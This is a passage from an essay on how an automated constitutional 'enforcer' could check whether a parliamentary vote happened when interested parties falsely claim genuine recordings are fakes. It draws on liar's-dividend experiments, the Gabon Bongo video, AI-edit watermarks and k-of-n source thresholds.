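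On a seven-point scale, the false claim raised the average rating of one politician's leadership from 2.97 to 4.39 and the other's from 3.01 to 4.07. Participants who read the claim were also more inclined to think the clip was manipulated. The average on that question, where 4 meant undecided, rose from 4.09 to 5.21 for one politician and from 3.32 to 4.12 for the other.

These differences are large, but the comparison favors the lie because an apology admits the misconduct. The experiment had no group that read no reply, so it can't separate the benefit of lying from the harm of confessing. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that the belief that the clip was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings. The participants were also mostly students with no stake in American state politics.

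People with a stake in the outcome may need less persuading. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) found that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Some supporters of the old term limit might sincerely believe that a genuine recording of the vote was fake.

Outside the laboratory, the tactic sometimes fails badly. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of him was AI-made and that anyone's voice was now easy to imitate. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked comments on his post. Only 1.9% accepted the claim, and 91.4% expressed distrust. Many commenters thought the insider jokes, local slang and overlapping voices were beyond the AI of the time. That argument is much weaker now. Others cited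 his reputation. The most-liked comments may not represent public opinion, but they show that a denial from someone with a poor reputation can achieve very little.

All of this evidence concerns people, and an AI model might react differently. But ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture shows that a model can reject a real event without any attacker's help. The safest rule is to give almost no weight to an interested party's unsupported claim that a record is fake. A blocker would call the recording fake whether or not it was, so the accusation has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

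### Gabon's New Year's address

A genuine recording can also look fake even if no one has tampered with it. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 and was abroad for months. The government released only a few pictures and a silent video of him, and some people thought he was dead. Then it published a video of his New Year's address. Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019) reports that critics noticed that he rarely blinked, about 13 times in two minutes, and that his speech sounded different. Bruno Ben Moubamba, who had run against Bongo in two elections, called the video a deepfake.

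Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, thought something looked wrong with the video, while the detection company Deeptrace Labs thought it was real, but neither was certain. Marc Ona Essangui, an activist who accused the government of hiding Bongo's condition, thought the man was Bongo and the stroke had changed his face and speech. MIT Technology Review reported that later forensic analysis found no manipulation.

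On January 7, 2019, a week after the address, soldiers took over state radio and attempted a coup, which failed within hours. The soldiers' own statement gives little support to the common account that a false suspicion of a deepfake helped cause the attempt. DW's *Gabon foils army coup attempt* (2019) quotes them as saying that the address "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to do his job. That complaint makes at least as much sense if they believed the video was real. Internet Without Borders' *Gabon* calls the video one of the triggers of the coup attempt, which could be true whether the soldiers thought it was real or fake.

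Gabon's constitution required the president of the senate to take over if the president was unfit to govern, and the country to hold an election within 60 days. An enforcer of that rule would have needed to know how ill Bongo was, but even a perfect signature on the video would only have shown that the video was authentic.

Bongo's blinking also shows how a blocker could find technical arguments against genuine footage. Unusual lighting, illness or a bad camera can all make a real video look fake. A blocker can also try many detectors and publish only the result that best supports their case. If ten detectors each wrongly flag 5% of genuine videos, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one will flag a given genuine video is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Young and colleagues warn in their Microsoft report that people increasingly use the results of AI detection to dismiss authentic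 content. An enforcer should therefore choose its detector before the vote and ignore results selected by an interested party.

### Real riots and false pictures

In France, genuine and fabricated images of the same events circulated together. Protests over living costs led to riots and looting on the weekend of October 17, 2026. Four days later, President Macron said in Qatar that people had seen AI-generated images of scenes that "never actually happened in France." According to the Associated Press report *Macron blasts ‘stupid’ claims by Trump, others blaming Muslims migrants for riots* (ABC News, 2026), he did not specify which images he meant or how he knew they were false.

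Macron was probably right that there were fakes. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) cites news reports that documented real fires and clashes as well as apparently AI-made pictures, such as one of a protester dressed as the Pink Panther. Macron was mainly complaining about foreign leaders who blamed migrants, and he was not denying that the riots had happened. But he did not identify any of the fake images, so someone who had seen a genuine video of looting could not tell whether he was calling it fake.

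A blocker could create the same confusion on purpose. After the real vote, the blocker might release a dozen fake recordings of it with members in the wrong seats, wait for them to spread, and then expose them. Each exposure would be correct, but together they might make the genuine recording seem fake too.

Planted forgeries should hardly affect the enforcer's estimate of whether the vote took place, because they could come from a forger inventing a vote or a blocker trying to discredit a real one. The enforcer should discard them and judge the remaining evidence. In Nigeria, the apparently fake committee report was right about some of the altered clauses, so exposing it as fake did not show that the gazette was accurate.

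A fake found in parliament's own archive suggests that someone has broken into the archive or corrupted its staff, so the enforcer should trust everything from the archive less. A blocker with access to the archive therefore has a reason to plant an obvious fake there, and the enforcer needs evidence of the vote stored elsewhere.

Popular AI proposes that officials who call footage fake should name the clip, explain a method of checking that others can repeat, and correct themselves if they are wrong. An enforcer could require the same before it investigates a file. But honest objectors may have no technical evidence. A member wrongly recorded as a supporter knows how they voted but may be unable to say how somebody altered the video. The requirement should therefore apply only to claims about files, not to testimony about the vote itself.

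### A small edit with an AI tool

Young and colleagues describe a way to make an authentic photograph look synthetic without saying anything false about it. The attacker opens the photograph in a generative AI tool and fills in or erases a minor detail. The tool correctly records in a signed manifest that AI modified part of the image, and adds a watermark. A simple checking site reads only the watermark and labels the photograph as AI-generated or modified. Many viewers will conclude that the scene never happened.

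In the invented parliament, a blocker could take a real photograph of the results board showing 214 votes and use AI to erase a water glass from the speaker's desk. The joint check by Nemecek and colleagues treats any image with an AI watermark as AI-made, so it would misclassify the photograph.

Young and colleagues propose showing people what the edit changed. The checking site would display a small copy of the original image and mark the region the tool altered, so anyone could see that the edit affected the glass and not the board. They also want social media platforms to let users download the complete manifest, because a short label cannot convey these details.

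This would work well for the water glass, as long as the manifest survives or the watermark leads to a stored copy. It would help less if the tool redrew the whole picture, because the marked region would cover everything and the small copy of the original might be too blurry to read the number on the board. An enforcer could instead ask whoever took the picture for the original, since an altered copy is no evidence that the original is false.

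A blocker could also change a picture's date. Young and colleagues describe an attacker who edits a picture's unsigned data to make a current event seem old. Sunday's vote could then appear to be from 2023. An enforcer that reads only signed data would avoid this.

Young and colleagues also warn that as people become used to seeing content credentials, they may grow suspicious of genuine recordings that lack them, including footage of human rights abuses. Similarly, an enforcer that treated every unsigned recording as suspect would distrust footage of the vote that opposition members filmed on ordinary phones.

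### Five of seven

A blocker can prevent some of the evidence from arriving without altering any of it. The difficulty depends on how many sources the enforcer requires. Suppose it consults seven independent sources, such as the gazette, parliament's log and several groups of observers, and accepts an amendment if at least five confirm it. A forger must corrupt five sources to pass off a false amendment, but a blocker can stop a real one by blocking only three, which leaves four.

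In general, if the enforcer requires *k* of *n* sources, a forger must corrupt *k* and a blocker must silence *n* − *k* + 1. The table's last column gives the chance that a real amendment fails without any attack, assuming each source independently fails to report 10% of the time.

| Confirmations required, out of seven | Sources a forger must corrupt | Sources a blocker must silence | Real amendment fails by accident |
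|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 15% |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 52% |

The number of sources needed to forge an act and the number needed to block one always add up to *n* + 1, which is eight here. Each extra confirmation that the designers require therefore means that a forger needs one more source and a blocker needs one fewer. Similarly, a stricter deepfake detector rejects more genuine recordings, which helps a blocker.

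If four of seven sources must confirm an act, a forger has to corrupt four and a blocker has to silence four, but silencing a source is usually easier. A power cut might be enough, whereas corrupting a source might take a signing key or a dishonest official. Accidental failures also help the blocker. If five of the seven must confirm and the blocker silences two, all of the remaining five must report. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, there is a 41% chance that at least one will not.

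Adding sources can make both attacks harder. If the enforcer requires confirmation from seven of 13 sources, an attacker must corrupt seven to forge an act or silence seven to block a genuine one. This works only if the new sources are independent, since a single government order might silence several at once.

The enforcer could also keep a list of reserve sources and use one whenever a regular source stops reporting. That would thwart many blockers, but a forger could then silence honest sources to bring in reserves that were easier to corrupt, so the reserves would need to be as secure as the sources they replaced.

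### When sources conflict

Suppose four sources confirm the amendment, two deny it and one is silent. A forger might have corrupted the four, or a blocker might have corrupted the two and silenced the seventh. The enforcer can't tell which from the pattern alone. It could delay its decision, ask the sources again, or hand the question to people.

Delay is useful when the cause is temporary, such as a broken connection or a correction that parliament has not yet published. But the old rule stays in force while the enforcer waits, which is what the blocker wants. A blocker who can raise a new doubt every week might extend the delay indefinitely. The constitution should limit how far a conflict can extend the normal waiting period. The enforcer could also take provisional steps, such as letting the president register as a candidate, and then decide on eligibility before the election. If it decided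 only afterwards, it might have to disqualify someone voters had just elected.

Asking again works best when the enforcer asks for something new or uses another route. In Gabon, a live public appearance by Bongo would have been far more informative than a second recorded address. If sources fail at random 10% of the time, a second request cuts the failure rate to 1%. But a blocker who has silenced a source once can probably silence it again.

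Parliament could also vote again in front of more observers, but some members may have changed their minds, taken bribes or lost their seats since the first vote. In Zimbabwe, parliament dissolved before the Senate had repeated its vote. A majority that wants to end the dispute quickly should have the option of a second vote, but a refusal to hold one should not invalidate the first.

People can consider things that an enforcer's rules leave out, such as whether the jokes in a recording sound like the supposed speaker, and they can question witnesses in person. But an enforcer is meant to constrain powerful people, and this response returns the decision to people whom the powerful may control. A president who controlled the highest court could move a case there just by creating a conflict between sources. The experiments on the liar's dividend also suggest that some of the people deciding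 would believe a false claim that genuine evidence was fake.

A panel drawn at random from a large group of judges, like the one O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for interpreting statutes, would be harder to control than a single court. The constitution could give the panel a deadline and one narrow question, whether at least 200 members voted for this text. It would also have to specify what happens if the panel misses the deadline. People who want to block a genuine amendment will try to obstruct the panel if the old rule then continues, and forgers will try to obstruct it if the amendment then takes effect.

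When sources are merely silent, the enforcer should ask again and try other routes. When they contradict each other and new evidence does not settle the matter, it should turn to the panel. It should delay only as long as these steps take, because a blocker benefits from every extra day.
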